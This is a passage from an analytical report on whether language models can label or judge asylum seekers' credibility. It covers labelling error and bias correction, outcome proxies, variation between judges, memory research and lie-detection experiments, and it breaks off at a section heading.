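The Danish prompts differed in content as well as wording, but rewording alone can also change labels. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) used a second model to rephrase a prompt in three ways, then used each version to label 1,000 work tasks as exposed to automation or not. The labels matched the original ones for 89%, 87% and 84% of the tasks. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), rearranging a prompt's clauses shifted the results by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings, while swapping in synonyms made no clear difference. *Say It Another Way* (2025) found that rewording hardly changed a model's average performance, because some types of rewording had large effects in opposite directions.

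A researcher who tries several prompts can at least see which labels change from one prompt to another, and could pass those decisions to an expert. Researchers can't identify these labels if they use only one prompt.

### How errors create a gap between nationalities

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the Board disbelieves applicants from country B more often than applicants from country A. The labels then only need to separate negative findings from all other decisions. The labeller's sensitivity is the share of negative findings that it labels negative. Its specificity is the share of all other decisions that it does not label negative.

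Take 1,000 invented decisions for each country, and suppose that the Board disbelieved exactly half of the applicants from both. The model has a sensitivity of 95% for both countries, but its specificity is 95% for country A and 85% for country B:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Negative findings labelled negative | 475 of 500 | 475 of 500 |
| Other decisions labelled negative | 25 of 500 | 75 of 500 |
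| All decisions labelled negative | 500 of 1,000 | 550 of 1,000 |
| Measured rate | 50% | 55% |

The model's errors have created a five-point gap where none exists. Even the figure for country A is correct partly by luck, because the model happened to miss 25 negative findings and raise 25 false alarms, which cancel out.

The model's accuracy over both countries is 92.5%, the same as Mistral-Small's best result on the Danish test, so the average score does not reveal the problem. A standard significance test would not reveal it either, because with 1,000 decisions per country this gap would be significant at the usual 5% level, and a larger collection would make it look even more certain.

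Case 4317 shows how such a difference could arise. If the Board often decides claims from one country by citing a relative who was disbelieved, models will give those claims negative labels that the codebook, as the experts first applied it, does not allow. Nobody knows whether this happens in the Danish data. The best model's 11 errors are too few to compare by nationality, and Humblot-Renaux and colleagues did not analyse whether performance changed over the two decades the decisions cover.

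Labelling errors that occur at the same rates in both groups cannot create a gap between them, but they shrink a real one. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, shows that the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). With a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 85%, that factor is 0.8. True rates of 60% and 40% would be measured as 63% and 47%, reducing a 20-point gap to 16 points.

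Unequal errors can do more damage than a lower score. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated 10,000 patient records in which a new drug raised the risk of a side effect, with a true effect of 1.0 on their scale. Three imaginary annotators labelled the records:

| Annotator's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 15% of all labels | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Missed 25% of side effects with the drug, 1% without it | 93.6% | 0.37 |
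| Missed 3% of side effects with the drug, 30% without it | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate annotator's labels gave the result closest to the truth about the drug's safety. The other two annotators had almost the same accuracy, about as high as Phi-4's on the Danish decisions, but one made the drug look much safer than it was and the other made it look more dangerous.

Yang and Wang found similar problems in real data. They had eight language models regrade pupils' essays from a trial of a reading programme in American schools. The programme appeared to help whichever model did the grading, but the estimated benefit ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, compared with 0.44 in the original study. The model whose grades correlated best with the human ones did not give the estimate closest to the original. In a second study, on how Russian state television assigns credit and blame for economic news, using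 some models' labels reversed the original finding.

### Correcting the measured rate

A researcher who knows the sensitivity and specificity can work back to the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published the method in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for labels produced by language models. The measured rate has two parts, the true negative findings that the model caught and the other decisions that it wrongly added:

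measured = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true)

Multiplying out the last part and collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

measured = true × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Subtracting (1 − specificity) from both sides and dividing by the bracket leaves the true rate on its own:

true = (measured + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

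For country A, this is (0.50 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.45 ÷ 0.90 = 50%. For country B, it is (0.55 + 0.85 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.40 ÷ 0.80 = 50%, which removes the false gap between the two countries.

This correction works only if the researcher uses separate error rates for each country, so a single published accuracy figure is not enough to correct a comparison between groups. The specificity across both countries is 90%. If the researcher used that figure for each country, the corrected rates would be 47% and 53%, and the false gap would grow from 5 points to almost 6.

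The correction also assumes that error rates measured on a checked sample hold for the other decisions. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) took its error rates from 164 checked pairs of comments on scientific papers, applied them to 65,704 pairs and listed this assumption as a limitation. The assumption can easily fail, as in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, where one checking model's error rate was 2% on a film catalogue and 22% on Amazon products. Error rates measured on recent Danish decisions might not hold for those from 2004.

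Deciding what counts as an error also takes judgement. The formula assumes the experts' labels are correct, so any doubt about cases like 919 and 4317 makes the sensitivity and specificity uncertain, and therefore the corrected rate too.

Finally, the error rates are themselves estimates, and dividing by a number below 1 magnifies any mistake in the measured rate. If sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, the denominator would be 0.2, so a one-point error in the measured rate would become a five-point error in the corrected rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is close to zero. Small checked samples also make the corrected result uncertain. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected two groups separately with 48 checked items each, and the corrected difference between them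 could have been anywhere from −15 to +20 points.

Correcting the labels therefore makes a researcher less likely to accuse the Board of a bias it does not have, but more likely to overlook a real one. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) tested statistical corrections that combine model labels with expert labels and are more elaborate than this formula. They produced fewer false findings than simply pooling the two kinds of label, but they missed real effects, or got their direction wrong, more often, by up to 60 percentage points.

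## Why the outcome of a case cannot stand in for credibility

Recording the outcome of a case takes much less work than having experts label its credibility. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues needed three experts and a codebook to label credibility in 273 decisions. To record the outcomes, they had a program search for a list of standard Danish phrases, such as the one for upholding a refusal, and filled in only about three cases by hand. Other researchers work with outcomes too. The *Dataset Card for AsyLex* lists 1,682 Canadian documents with a checked outcome label, and Muddamsetty, Jahromi and colleagues, some of whom also worked on RAB-Cred, set out to use a neural network to predict outcomes from more than 15,515 Danish decisions.

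Using the recorded outcome of a case as a proxy for credibility, which nobody can observe, means assuming that applicants who won told the truth and applicants who lost did not. This assumption holds only if the outcome shows whether the official believed the applicant, and if the official's belief matches what really happened. Using the outcome to identify who needs protection also requires assuming that a true account means danger on return.

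### From the outcome to the credibility finding

RAB-Cred records both the outcome and the credibility label for each case, which allows a direct comparison. Experts labelled the credibility finding positive in 80.6% of cases where the Board reversed a refusal, but negative in only 66.3% of cases where it upheld one. A reversal is the better indicator of the credibility finding because an applicant normally wins only if the Board both believes the account and sees a danger in it, and can lose on either point alone.

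Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also write that 41.5% of decisions either contain no credibility finding or have an outcome that contradicts it. This figure is probably a mistake. The accompanying chart covers 273 decisions, and 83 of them (30.4%) belong to this group. Dividing 83 by 200, the size of the test set alone, gives exactly 41.5%. The other percentages also support the lower figure. The group makes up 19.4% of reversals and 33.7% of upheld refusals, so its share of the two combined cannot exceed 33.7%, and only a large number of cases sent back to the Immigration Service could raise the total to 41.5%. A recount would settle the matter, but the *RAB-Cred* team releases the labels and outcomes only on request.

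Even at 30%, the outcome is a poor label for credibility. When it was used in place of the experts' labels on the test set, it had a macro F1 of 53%. The rule labels an upheld refusal "negative", a reversal "positive" and a case that is sent back "absent". But the Board often refuses a case on risk without deciding credibility, and the rule labels all of these cases "negative", as if the Board had disbelieved the applicant. If the rule never labelled a case "absent" correctly, its F1 scores for the other two labels would have to average about 80% to give a macro F1 of 53%. The outcome may therefore be a fair guide to the Board's credibility finding when there is one, but it hardly helps to tell whether the Board made one.

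The Board believed the Egyptian man who feared his father, but refused him because a majority thought he could live safely elsewhere in Egypt. It recorded no dissent about his credibility, so the members who disagreed about the outcome apparently still believed him.

The opposite happened to a 63-year-old Kurdish woman from Syria. She had held a Danish residence permit since 2016 because of general conditions in Syria, and in 2020 the Immigration Service refused to extend it. She told the authorities about the political activities of her husband, sons and sons-in-law, and said that officials had come to the house to arrest the family shortly before they left. In February 2021, the Board decided that it could not rely on her statements, and it no longer considered Damascus dangerous for everyone who lived there. It still extended her permit, because sending her back would have violated her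 right to family life under the European Convention on Human Rights. She could not read, had never lived alone and had eight of her nine children in Denmark.

A dataset of outcomes would record the claimant's case as a success, and anyone using the outcome as a proxy for credibility would conclude that the Board believed her. The Board did accept, on her word, that she had no family left in Syria. But it rejected her account of persecution, which is why both experts confidently labelled the credibility finding negative.

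### From the finding to the truth

Researchers could avoid these errors by labelling the credibility finding itself, as the Danish team did. But that finding is an official's conclusion, which can be wrong.

The University of Copenhagen quotes a Danish decision that counted a discrepancy against an applicant. He had told the Swedish authorities that the Taliban detained him for two years, and the Danish authorities that it was about three. Someone who invented the detention might give two different figures, but so might someone who lost track of time while detained. The decision cannot show whether he invented it.

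Other findings depend on what an official considers plausible. In August 2026, a gay man from Venezuela testified in a Chicago court that local police officers had kidnapped and assaulted him. The judge did not believe that two officers and their victim could have fitted onto one motorcycle, according to *It's nearly impossible to get asylum in Chicago immigration court*, an investigation by Fitzpatrick, Cardona-Maguigad and Chen for the *Chicago Sun-Times* and the radio station WBEZ. The judge also decided that the officers had acted out of a personal grudge, which is a legal reason to deny asylum even if the account is true. The denial alone does not show how much the doubt about the motorcycle mattered.

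Independent evidence would help, but it is rare. Torture is a partial exception because a doctor can examine the applicant. *Machine Learning and Asylum Adjudications* (Katsikouli, Byrne and colleagues, 2022) analysed about 8,000 Danish appeal decisions and found that applicants who reported torture won twice as often when an examination supported their claim. However, few of the cases involved torture, and most of those had no supporting examination.

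The same study complicates the University of Copenhagen analysis that found inconsistencies to be decisive. Katsikouli and colleagues searched the decisions for language about discrepancies and found it in nearly 40%. Applicants without a recorded discrepancy won only very slightly more often. Both results could be right, because a text search treats a wrong date the same as a contradiction in a central part of the story. The study also compared discrepancies with outcomes, so refusals unrelated to belief could have hidden any effect that discrepancies had on whether the Board believed the applicant.

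### From the truth to danger on return

A true account of the past does not show what will happen next. The Board refused the Afghan man in case 919 and later protected him, after his own risk had changed. In both decisions, it held that his family's old conflict with the Taliban was no ground for asylum.

Someone can also tell a false story and still be in danger. A member of a persecuted minority might invent an arrest because he doubts that his membership alone will convince anyone. An official may correctly conclude that the arrest never happened, but returning the applicant could still get him killed.

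In *What "Real Risk" Means For AI-Assisted Refugee Status Determination* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Hertz, Byrne and Gammeltoft-Hansen argue that current AI is badly suited to this last step, in which officials decide whether an applicant faces a "real risk" of persecution or irreparable harm. A risk can be real without being likely. The researchers accept that models can detect small risks across a large dataset, such as a portfolio of loans, but doubt that a model can determine whether one particular person's risk exceeds a low threshold. They add that language models tend to make up answers when they should express uncertainty.

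Their article reports no experiment, but simple arithmetic supports the first doubt. Take 100 applicants who each have a one-in-ten chance of persecution, which can be enough for a well-founded fear. If a state returned them all, about 10 would suffer persecution and 90 would not. A model that predicted "no persecution" for everyone would be correct for about 90 of them. If officials used its predictions to decide the claims, they would wrongly refuse all 100.

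A more useful model would give the probability itself. Weather forecasters do this well, but they can compare thousands of forecasts with the next day's weather. To check a stated 10% risk of persecution, somebody would have to follow a large group of similar people after their return. Even 100 people would be too few to distinguish a 10% risk from a 5% risk, because either could easily lead to seven cases.

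### Outcomes also depend on the judge

The outcome of a case partly reflects who decided it. Hertz and colleagues mention two phrases that scholars use for this, "luck of the draw" and "refugee roulette". The first comes from the title of Rehaag's earlier study of refugee cases in Canada's Federal Court, and the second from a 2007 study of the American system by Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag.

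Much of the evidence comes from the United States. *Bias, Consistency, and Partisanship in U.S. Asylum Cases* (Raman, Vera and Manna, 2022) reports that the 2007 study found female judges granted asylum 44% more often than male judges. Judges who had worked for a non-profit organisation or a private immigration firm also granted it more often. In 2016, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government, found similar differences even after controlling for the court and the type of case. Between 2017 and 2022, judges' approval rates ranged from 0% for one in Houston to 99% for one in San Francisco, according to *Judging the Judges in Immigration Court* (2022), a post on the asylum lawyer's blog The Asylumist.

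Comparing a judge in Houston with one in San Francisco proves little by itself, because the two may see very different applicants. Comparisons within one court are stronger if it assigns cases at random, because its judges should then get a similar mix of strong and weak claims, and a lasting difference between them must come from the judges. Type Investigations' *A Culture of No* (2018) mentions a courthouse where one judge was 1,820% more likely to grant relief than a colleague. That is about 19 times as likely, which could mean grant rates of 77% and 4%, or 19% and 1%.

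Such differences in grant rates imply a minimum number of mistakes. Suppose one judge grants 20 of 100 claims and another would grant 60 of the same 100. They disagree on at least 40 claims. If each claim has a right answer, one of the judges is wrong about each of those 40, so at least 20% of their 200 decisions are mistakes. The rates don't show which judge made them. Equal rates wouldn't prove that the judges agreed, since each could grant 40 claims but choose different people.

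Courts do not always assign cases to judges at random. Eva Saltzman, a Chicago judge whom the government fired in July 2026, handled only the cases of people in detention, and detained applicants tend to do worse. From 2009 to 2018, courts ordered the deportation of 74% of asylum seekers who stayed in custody and 44% of the others, the Los Angeles Times (2020) reported. Applicants with lawyers also do better. LexisNexis' *Speeding Up the Asylum Process Leads to Mixed Results* summarises figures for 2022, when courts granted asylum to 18% of applicants without a lawyer and to more than two and a half times that share of those with one. Some of this gap could arise because lawyers choose stronger cases.

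Raman and colleagues tried to measure how much of the variation in decisions has nothing to do with the applicant. They compared each decision in nearly 6 million US immigration proceedings with others involving the same nationality, court and five-year period. One score measures how often other judges reached the same decision. Another measures how often courts decided the opposite way under a different president's party or in a state with different politics. They conclude that the two scores explain 58.54% of the variation, and that the outcome therefore depends mostly on politics and the judge.

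That conclusion is too strong. The dataset has no information on the merits of the claims, so two Hondurans in the same court count as similar even if one has a bullet wound and the other has no evidence. The scores also depend partly on the decision they are supposed to explain. In a group where 90% of applicants lose whatever the politics, a grant gets a partisanship score of about 0.9 and a denial gets about 0.1, so anyone who sees the score can guess the decision. Some of the 58.54% may come from this dependence. The comparisons between judges in the same court are better evidence, and they are enough to show that an outcome depends partly on the judge.

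The Danish data can't show whether the same is true there, because the published summaries don't name the Board members who decided each case.

### Outcomes also depend on the policy of the day

Approval rates can change much faster than applicants' honesty does. Fitzpatrick and colleagues calculated from court data that US immigration courts approved 2.1% of asylum cases in the first eight months of 2026, down from 8.8% the year before. In Chicago, the rate fell from 14.6% to 3.3%.

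TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026), a report from a non-profit that collects US government data, gives a grant rate of 5.5% for June 2026. The two figures probably differ because they include different cases. One new Chicago judge had 802 asylum cases, of which he granted 13, denied 212 and declared 511 abandoned. He granted 1.6% of all his cases, but 5.8% of those he granted or denied. The newspaper's figures for individual judges include the abandoned cases.

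A case can count as abandoned because the applicant missed a hearing or never gave fingerprints. In January 2026, 20% of asylum seekers missed their hearings, twice the share of a year earlier. Castillo reports in *Asylum approvals plummet as fearful immigrants skip hearings* that many were too afraid to come. An outcome label would mark these people as unsuccessful, and using it as a proxy for credibility would count them as disbelieved, although no judge had heard them.

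Several things changed at once, and the data do not separate their effects. TRAC counted 279 judges who left or lost their jobs in fiscal years 2025 and 2026, about 38% of the number employed before. Michigan Public's *The Trump administration has undercut the U.S. asylum program* (2026) reports that the administration credits the lower approval rate to its dismissals and to new judges whose rulings fit its priorities. But most of the judges who stayed also became stricter. Of the 130 who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026, three-quarters denied a larger share at the end than at the start, and the increase averaged 33 percentage points.

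The rules also changed when the Board of Immigration Appeals, whose decisions bind the immigration courts, issued new rulings. Saltzman said she then had to refuse people whose eligibility would have seemed clear to her three years earlier. The same judge could believe the same testimony before and after the rulings but reach opposite results.

Changes in who applies may explain some of the fall in the grant rate. The Asylumist's *Rumors of Asylum's Death Have Been Greatly Somewhat Slightly Exaggerated* (2026) points out that people who crossed the southern border without a visa face more obstacles than those who arrived with one. The decline also began before the change of government. An earlier TRAC report found that the grant rate halved between August 2023 and August 2025, with no visible break when Trump took office. Still, a researcher who used outcomes as credibility labels would have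 to conclude that the share of truthful applicants fell from more than half early in Biden's term to one in 18 in June 2026, which no plausible change in the applicants could explain.

Denmark had a smaller shift of this kind. Katsikouli and colleagues found that the Board reversed unusually many refusals in 2013. The Board's membership changed that year, but the reversal rate fell in 2014 and barely moved when the membership changed again in 2016. The researchers therefore consider a new legal interpretation a more likely cause than the change in members. On that explanation, the Board reversed refusals until the Immigration Service adopted the new interpretation too.

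### What a model would learn from old outcomes

Suppose a developer trains a model on US decisions from fiscal year 2022, when judges granted 46% of claims. The model learns which features went with a grant under that year's judges and rules. If the developer applies it to 1,000 similar cases from June 2026, it will predict about 460 grants, while the judges granted about 55. At least 405 predictions will be wrong, so the model will match the judges' decisions in at most about 60% of cases, compared with more than 94% for a program that always printed "denied".

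Retraining the model on recent decisions would raise its score, mainly by teaching it to predict a denial almost every time. Neither version would have learned anything new about who tells the truth. Models for other courts have also lost accuracy when they were not kept up to date. In one study that Katsikouli and colleagues cite, a model's accuracy in predicting European Court of Human Rights decisions fell from 75% to 58% when its developers were late in updating it.

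High accuracy can be misleading when one outcome is much more common than the other. In one US study, a model predicted 80% of asylum outcomes from only the judge's identity and the applicant's nationality. That figure can't be treated as proof of bias without knowing how often the model would have been right by always choosing the more common outcome. Katsikouli and colleagues tested this on the Danish decisions. One simple type of model reached about 78% accuracy on the full collection, almost regardless of which facts it was given. On a sample with equal numbers of wins and losses, its accuracy was only 44% to 62%, so it had mostly been guessing "refused". Another type reached 82% on the balanced sample, so some of the recorded facts do predict the result.

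Religion and the type of claim were among the strongest predictors. A model that used an applicant's religion would worry developers in most fields, but the developer of an asylum model cannot simply remove religion, because it can be the reason for the persecution. Hertz and colleagues warn about proxy discrimination, in which a model uses a neutral fact, such as a postcode, that tracks a protected trait. An asylum model could also use the protected trait directly, and its developer would struggle to separate the legally relevant part of the pattern from past prejudice.

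A model that labels credibility findings does not go out of date in quite the same way. If a judge in 2026 writes that she believes an applicant but refuses him under a new rule, the correct label is still "positive". Such labels could help researchers find out whether judges now disbelieve more people or apply stricter law to people they believe. Researchers would need the judges' written reasons, which the court data that Raman and colleagues used do not contain.

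### Why the correct answer does not arrive later

In many fields, a bad proxy does limited harm because people eventually discover the errors. A bank learns whether the people it lends to repay, but not whether the people it turned down would have repaid.

An asylum authority rarely finds out whether its decision was right. If it grants protection, the applicant stays, and nobody learns what would have happened to them in their home country. If it refuses, the applicant may be removed, go into hiding or move to a third country, and states rarely follow what happens next. A returned applicant who is not heard from may be safe, in prison or dead.

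Better monitoring of people after their return would save some lives, expose some mistakes and teach researchers something about danger. It would not give researchers a set of correct answers, because it would not show whether the testimony was true. Someone who returns safely may have faced a real risk and been lucky, while someone whom the police arrest on return may still have invented the earlier arrest that the official did not believe.

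Hertz and colleagues give another reason why there is no "ground truth", or set of known correct answers. They argue that decision-makers are too arbitrary for their past decisions to serve as one. Raman and colleagues likewise write that there is no objectively "correct" decision to compare with, so they compared judges with each other. But Hertz and colleagues also call officials' initial disbelief apparently unfounded, because statistics often show that most applicants are entitled to protection. This is inconsistent, because those statistics count outcomes, which they had just rejected as a benchmark. By the same reasoning, the American figures for June 2026 would justify disbelieving almost every applicant.

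### When consistency would help

The arbitrariness of human decisions is also the best argument for using models. If the result depends on which judge an applicant gets, a tool that reduced those differences might make the system fairer, even if nobody could measure its accuracy. Hertz and colleagues oppose replacing the decision-maker, but they suggest tools that flag unusual patterns, such as a long run of refusals, or that set out the best explanation for each possible result before an official chooses one. They also suggest using AI to look for translation errors.

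Researchers can show that judges decide similar cases differently without knowing which decisions are correct. If two judges receive similar cases at random and one grants three times as many, something is wrong. Accurate credibility labels would make this comparison more precise because they could show whether the judges differ in whom they believe or in how they assess risk.

Reducing variation is riskier. Suppose three officials each decide 80% of cases correctly and make their mistakes independently. If the majority decided, the result would be right whenever all three were right or exactly two were:

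0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6%

Here the officials' mistakes are scattered, and pooling their judgments removes many of them. Now suppose that all three have the same wrong idea about how a gay man from a religious family behaves, and each decides only 40% of such cases correctly. The majority would be right in:

0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 35.2%

The officials would now be wrong more often, even though they would agree with each other more. A model trained on their past decisions would tend to learn the majority's view and would apply it to every applicant of this kind.

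Consistency improves accuracy when officials differ for reasons unrelated to the case and are right more often than not. It also helps when there is something to check, such as a mistranslated date or an outdated country report. Raman and colleagues cite research that attributes some of the variation between judges to the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of similar results makes the opposite result more likely next time. A warning would help a judge who is about to refuse someone because the last three applicants won.

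However, when all the judges in a court share a tendency, they score well on a measure of consistency. *A Culture of No* describes El Paso, where all the judges denied nearly all asylum claims. Because Raman and colleagues compare judges within the same court, every judge there would get a consistency score close to 1. The same can happen across a whole country. When judges grant half of all claims, two decisions picked at random agree 50% of the time. At the grant rate of June 2026, they agree about 90% of the time. The US Department of Justice told the Chicago reporters that it was hearing cases "fairly, expeditiously and uniformly", and on this measure the courts have become more uniform.

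In a court where most judges assess claims well, a tool that flags judges who depart from the average might catch one who refuses everybody, but in El Paso the same tool would flag the first judge who started to grant asylum.

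## Whether a model can judge an applicant's truthfulness

To judge an applicant's truthfulness, a model would have to read the interview and reach its own conclusion. The team that produced the Danish labels ruled out this use. Automated credibility scoring is still mainly a proposal. Kinchin and Mougouei expect that AI could make credibility assessments more consistent, but they warn that it could also copy its developers' assumptions and that it has limited ability to account for what trauma does to memory.

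A model would have only the testimony and the same signs of credibility that officials use. If those signs are unreliable, a model that applies them will be unreliable too.

### The signs that officials look for

Officials mainly ask whether an account is consistent, detailed and plausible, whether it fits what they know about the country, and whether the applicant mentioned the important facts early. There are no binding international rules on how to weigh these indicators. Jarlner and colleagues (2026) reviewed 117 journal articles and describe credibility as a "fuzzy concept", with vague boundaries and a meaning that depends on context. Some researchers treat it as a feature of the testimony and others as a trait of the person. Jarlner and colleagues conclude that some indicators still in use are scientifically and legally flawed.

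A developer would have to specify which of the two meanings is intended, because the prompt "Is this applicant credible?" could refer to either. People don't reliably distinguish them either. *An Experimental Test of Stereotype Congruency in Credibility Assessments* (Ekelund, Skrifvars and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with asylum claims based on sexual orientation, in which the applicant's perceived moral character was the strongest predictor of credibility ratings. Applicants who seemed competent got lower ratings. Fitting a stereotype made no difference, although the researchers had expected it to.

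A sign of lying is useful only if it is more common in false accounts than in true ones. If 60% of liars and 60% of truthful applicants contradict themselves, an official learns nothing from a contradiction. Most of the research on asylum seekers shows how often truthful people display a supposed sign of lying, but not how often liars do.

### Consistency and memory

*Untested assumptions* (Herlihy and Turner, 2015) cites a 2005 study in which the most common rule of thumb among Swedish Migration Board staff was to look for contradictions between interviews. The rule assumes that people who tell the truth give the same account each time.

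In *Discrepancies in autobiographical memories*, Herlihy, Scragg and Turner (2002) studied 27 Kosovan and 12 Bosnian refugees in England. All had received permission to stay through group programmes, so they had never needed to convince anyone of their story and had no obvious reason to invent one. Herlihy interviewed each person twice through an interpreter, between 3 and 32 weeks apart. Both times, the refugees answered the same 15 questions about a traumatic event and similar questions about a non-traumatic one. They also rated each detail as central or peripheral to the experience.

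The researchers counted every detail that differed in the second interview, including new information, and divided the total by the number of details in the first. The average was 0.32, so a person who gave 50 details the first time would have about 16 discrepancies. One man first said that military police had "slapped around" his group, and later said that the police had beaten them badly.

All 39 refugees had discrepancies, so a rule that treats any discrepancy as a sign of lying would have flagged all of them. A more lenient rule could flag only people whose discrepancy rate was more than one standard deviation above the average, here 0.46. If the rates roughly followed a bell curve, that rule would still have flagged about six.

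Discrepancies were more common in peripheral details than in central ones. They also increased with the time between interviews among refugees with severe symptoms of post-traumatic stress (a correlation of 0.70), but not among the others. An authority that takes longer to decide could therefore make its most traumatised applicants look less credible. But the researchers had not predicted this result and acknowledge that it could be due to chance. The Bosnians also waited an average of 159 days between interviews, compared with 29 for the Kosovans, so some other difference between the groups may have contributed.

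The study had no comparison group of people with invented stories. Liars might have had more discrepancies than these refugees, or fewer if they had rehearsed.

*Are Two Interviews Better Than One?* reports a 2013 experiment in which the researchers knew what the witnesses had seen, which is rare in research on refugees. They interviewed the witnesses immediately after an event and again two or seven days later. Details that a witness gave both times were correct in 88% of cases. New details made up about a fifth of the second interview, and 71% of them were correct. Outright contradictions were extremely rare. Although repeated details were more reliable than new ones, witnesses who repeated more of their account were hardly more accurate overall, with a correlation of 0.16 that was too weak to distinguish from chance in that sample.

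A model that compares two transcripts could easily count every addition as an inconsistency, although most additions in this experiment were true. The delays were only a few days, but in asylum cases months or years can pass between the first interview and an appeal.

Dates cause particular trouble. *Associations between memory loss and trauma in US asylum seekers* describes affidavits from clinicians who had examined applicants. In one case, a 75-year-old woman from the Democratic Republic of Congo compressed events from several years into a few months. Applicants without a diagnosis can also get dates wrong. Evans Cameron, in *Refugee status determination and the limits of memory*, points out that gaps and changes are characteristic of memory in general, and typically get worse when vulnerable people recall upsetting events under stress.

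### Detail, plausibility and late disclosure

Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, cite a survey in which deception researchers considered detail the best-supported cue to whether someone is telling the truth. But Herlihy and Turner summarise research showing that asylum seekers with post-traumatic stress and depression are more likely to have overgeneral memory. Such a person may remember that "the guards used to beat us" but be unable to describe one particular beating. A model that treats detail as a sign of truthfulness could therefore disbelieve someone because they are depressed.

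Plausibility depends on what the listener considers normal. The Chicago judge who doubted that three men could fit onto one motorcycle had to rely on his own idea of how police officers in Venezuela behave. *Culture and credibility* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly studied how culture affects the way officials obtain and evaluate asylum seekers' statements, even though memory varies between cultures in some respects. A model may have been trained on more text about Venezuela than the judge has read, but its assessment of a particular evening would still be a guess based on general patterns.

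Country information is a firmer basis because it comes from outside the testimony, and a model connected to good reports could search them much faster than an official. However, an applicant's answers about a place also depend on how the interview went. *My maternal home, like my mother's place* (2026), a case study from Sweden, shows how the participants in an interpreted interview together build and dispute an account of a place. The model would read only the transcript. If the interpreter chose the wrong word for a type of village, the mismatch with the country report would look like the applicant's mistake.

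More checking can also raise the standard applicants have to meet. Westerling (2022), in *Technology-related Risks to the Right to Asylum*, argues that officials tend to trust digital evidence too much, such as phone data or voice analysis, and that this may in practice increase the applicant's burden of proof. Kinchin and Mougouei have a similar concern about tools that make facts easier to corroborate. Once most applicants have a digital trace that supports their story, an applicant who left his phone behind may look suspicious.

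Late disclosure is probably the weakest sign of whether someone who survived the worst abuse is telling the truth. Katona, Abbas and colleagues report in *The Texture of Narrative Dilemmas* that the British Home Office often cites it when refusing a claim. Yet *Refugee blues* recounts that people who had experienced sexual violence reported more difficulty disclosing personal information in Home Office interviews. They also felt more shame and were more likely to dissociate, or lose touch with their surroundings, during the interview. The original study, *Impact of sexual violence on disclosure during Home Office interviews*, adds that torture survivors often distrust people in authority and avoid painful memories.

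These signs can also conflict. An official who asks for more detail in a second interview invites new information, which may then count as inconsistent or late.

### How well people and models detect lies

People are poor at telling true statements from false ones. *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* (Markowitz and Hancock, 2024) reports experiments in which people were right 50% to 53% of the time and judged 59% to 64% of statements to be true. The language models in that study judged even more to be true, 67% to 99%.

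Markowitz and Levine ran the largest of the tests described here. They collected 700 statements from five earlier studies: hotel reviews, opinions about friends, court testimony, and two sets of interviews in which students denied cheating in a quiz. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged each statement as truthful or deceptive. Each prompt explained one of seven theories of deception, and in half the runs the models also received relevant passages from publications on that theory. Of the 39,200 judgments, 54.6% were correct, which is about the usual figure for people. The passages made no difference to accuracy.

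The result is weaker than it looks. The published counts show that 416 of the 700 statements were true, so a program that always answered "truthful" would have been right 59.4% of the time. None of the seven theories got the models that far. Scoring true and false statements separately avoids this problem. In the table, the last column is the average of the two scores, and guessing would produce 50%:

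| Theory in the prompt | Statements judged truthful | Correct on true statements | Correct on false statements | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful accounts have more details and complications | 47% | 55% | 65% | 60% |
| Truthful accounts have details that someone could check | 32% | 39% | 78% | 59% |
| Liars leak emotion | 56% | 58% | 47% | 52% |
| People believe others by default | 88% | 89% | 13% | 51% |

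The other three theories averaged between 49% and 52%. The last theory in the table, with 57.9% correct, is among the most accurate in the paper, but the models reached this figure by believing nearly everyone in a collection where most statements were true.

The choice of theory affected how often the models believed people much more than it affected how well they told truth from lies. Markowitz and Levine conclude that when the text offered no real evidence, a theory gave the models a rule for deciding. An asylum authority's guidance would probably work the same way if a developer put it into a prompt. Guidance that stressed checkable details might make the model look rigorous while it rejected most true accounts.

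Accuracy also varied with the type of statement, reaching 72% on hotel reviews under one theory but never exceeding 54% on opinions about friends. In one set of interviews about cheating, the models classified only about 20% of the honest students as truthful under two of the theories when the prompt also included the retrieved passages.

An earlier series of 12 studies found the same harshness towards people who deny something. In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, Markowitz and Levine (2025) had an older Google model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, judge recorded statements. It was most accurate on statements about feelings towards friends, at 57.7%. In one study, it judged 85.8% of lies correctly but only 19.5% of truths (MSUToday, 2025). Its accuracy fell to 15.9% when the researchers used a realistic share of liars (preprint of *The (In)Efficacy of AI Personas*).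 The model also did worse than chance on interviews that people judge correctly more than 70% of the time.

Researchers therefore can't predict from these results whether a model would be too trusting or too suspicious of asylum applicants. None of the experiments used asylum interviews. These interviews resemble interrogations because an official questions someone who has a lot to lose, but the applicant is usually describing harm they suffered, not denying wrongdoing.

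*What if Deception Cannot be Detected* (2025) suggests one reason why the models labelled so many statements truthful. They seemed to judge whether a statement was factually plausible, not whether the writer intended to deceive. Most lies are plausible, because liars want to be believed. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made smaller models label statements deceptive more often, while larger ones still labelled most statements truthful.

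### The best results, and what a verdict would be worth

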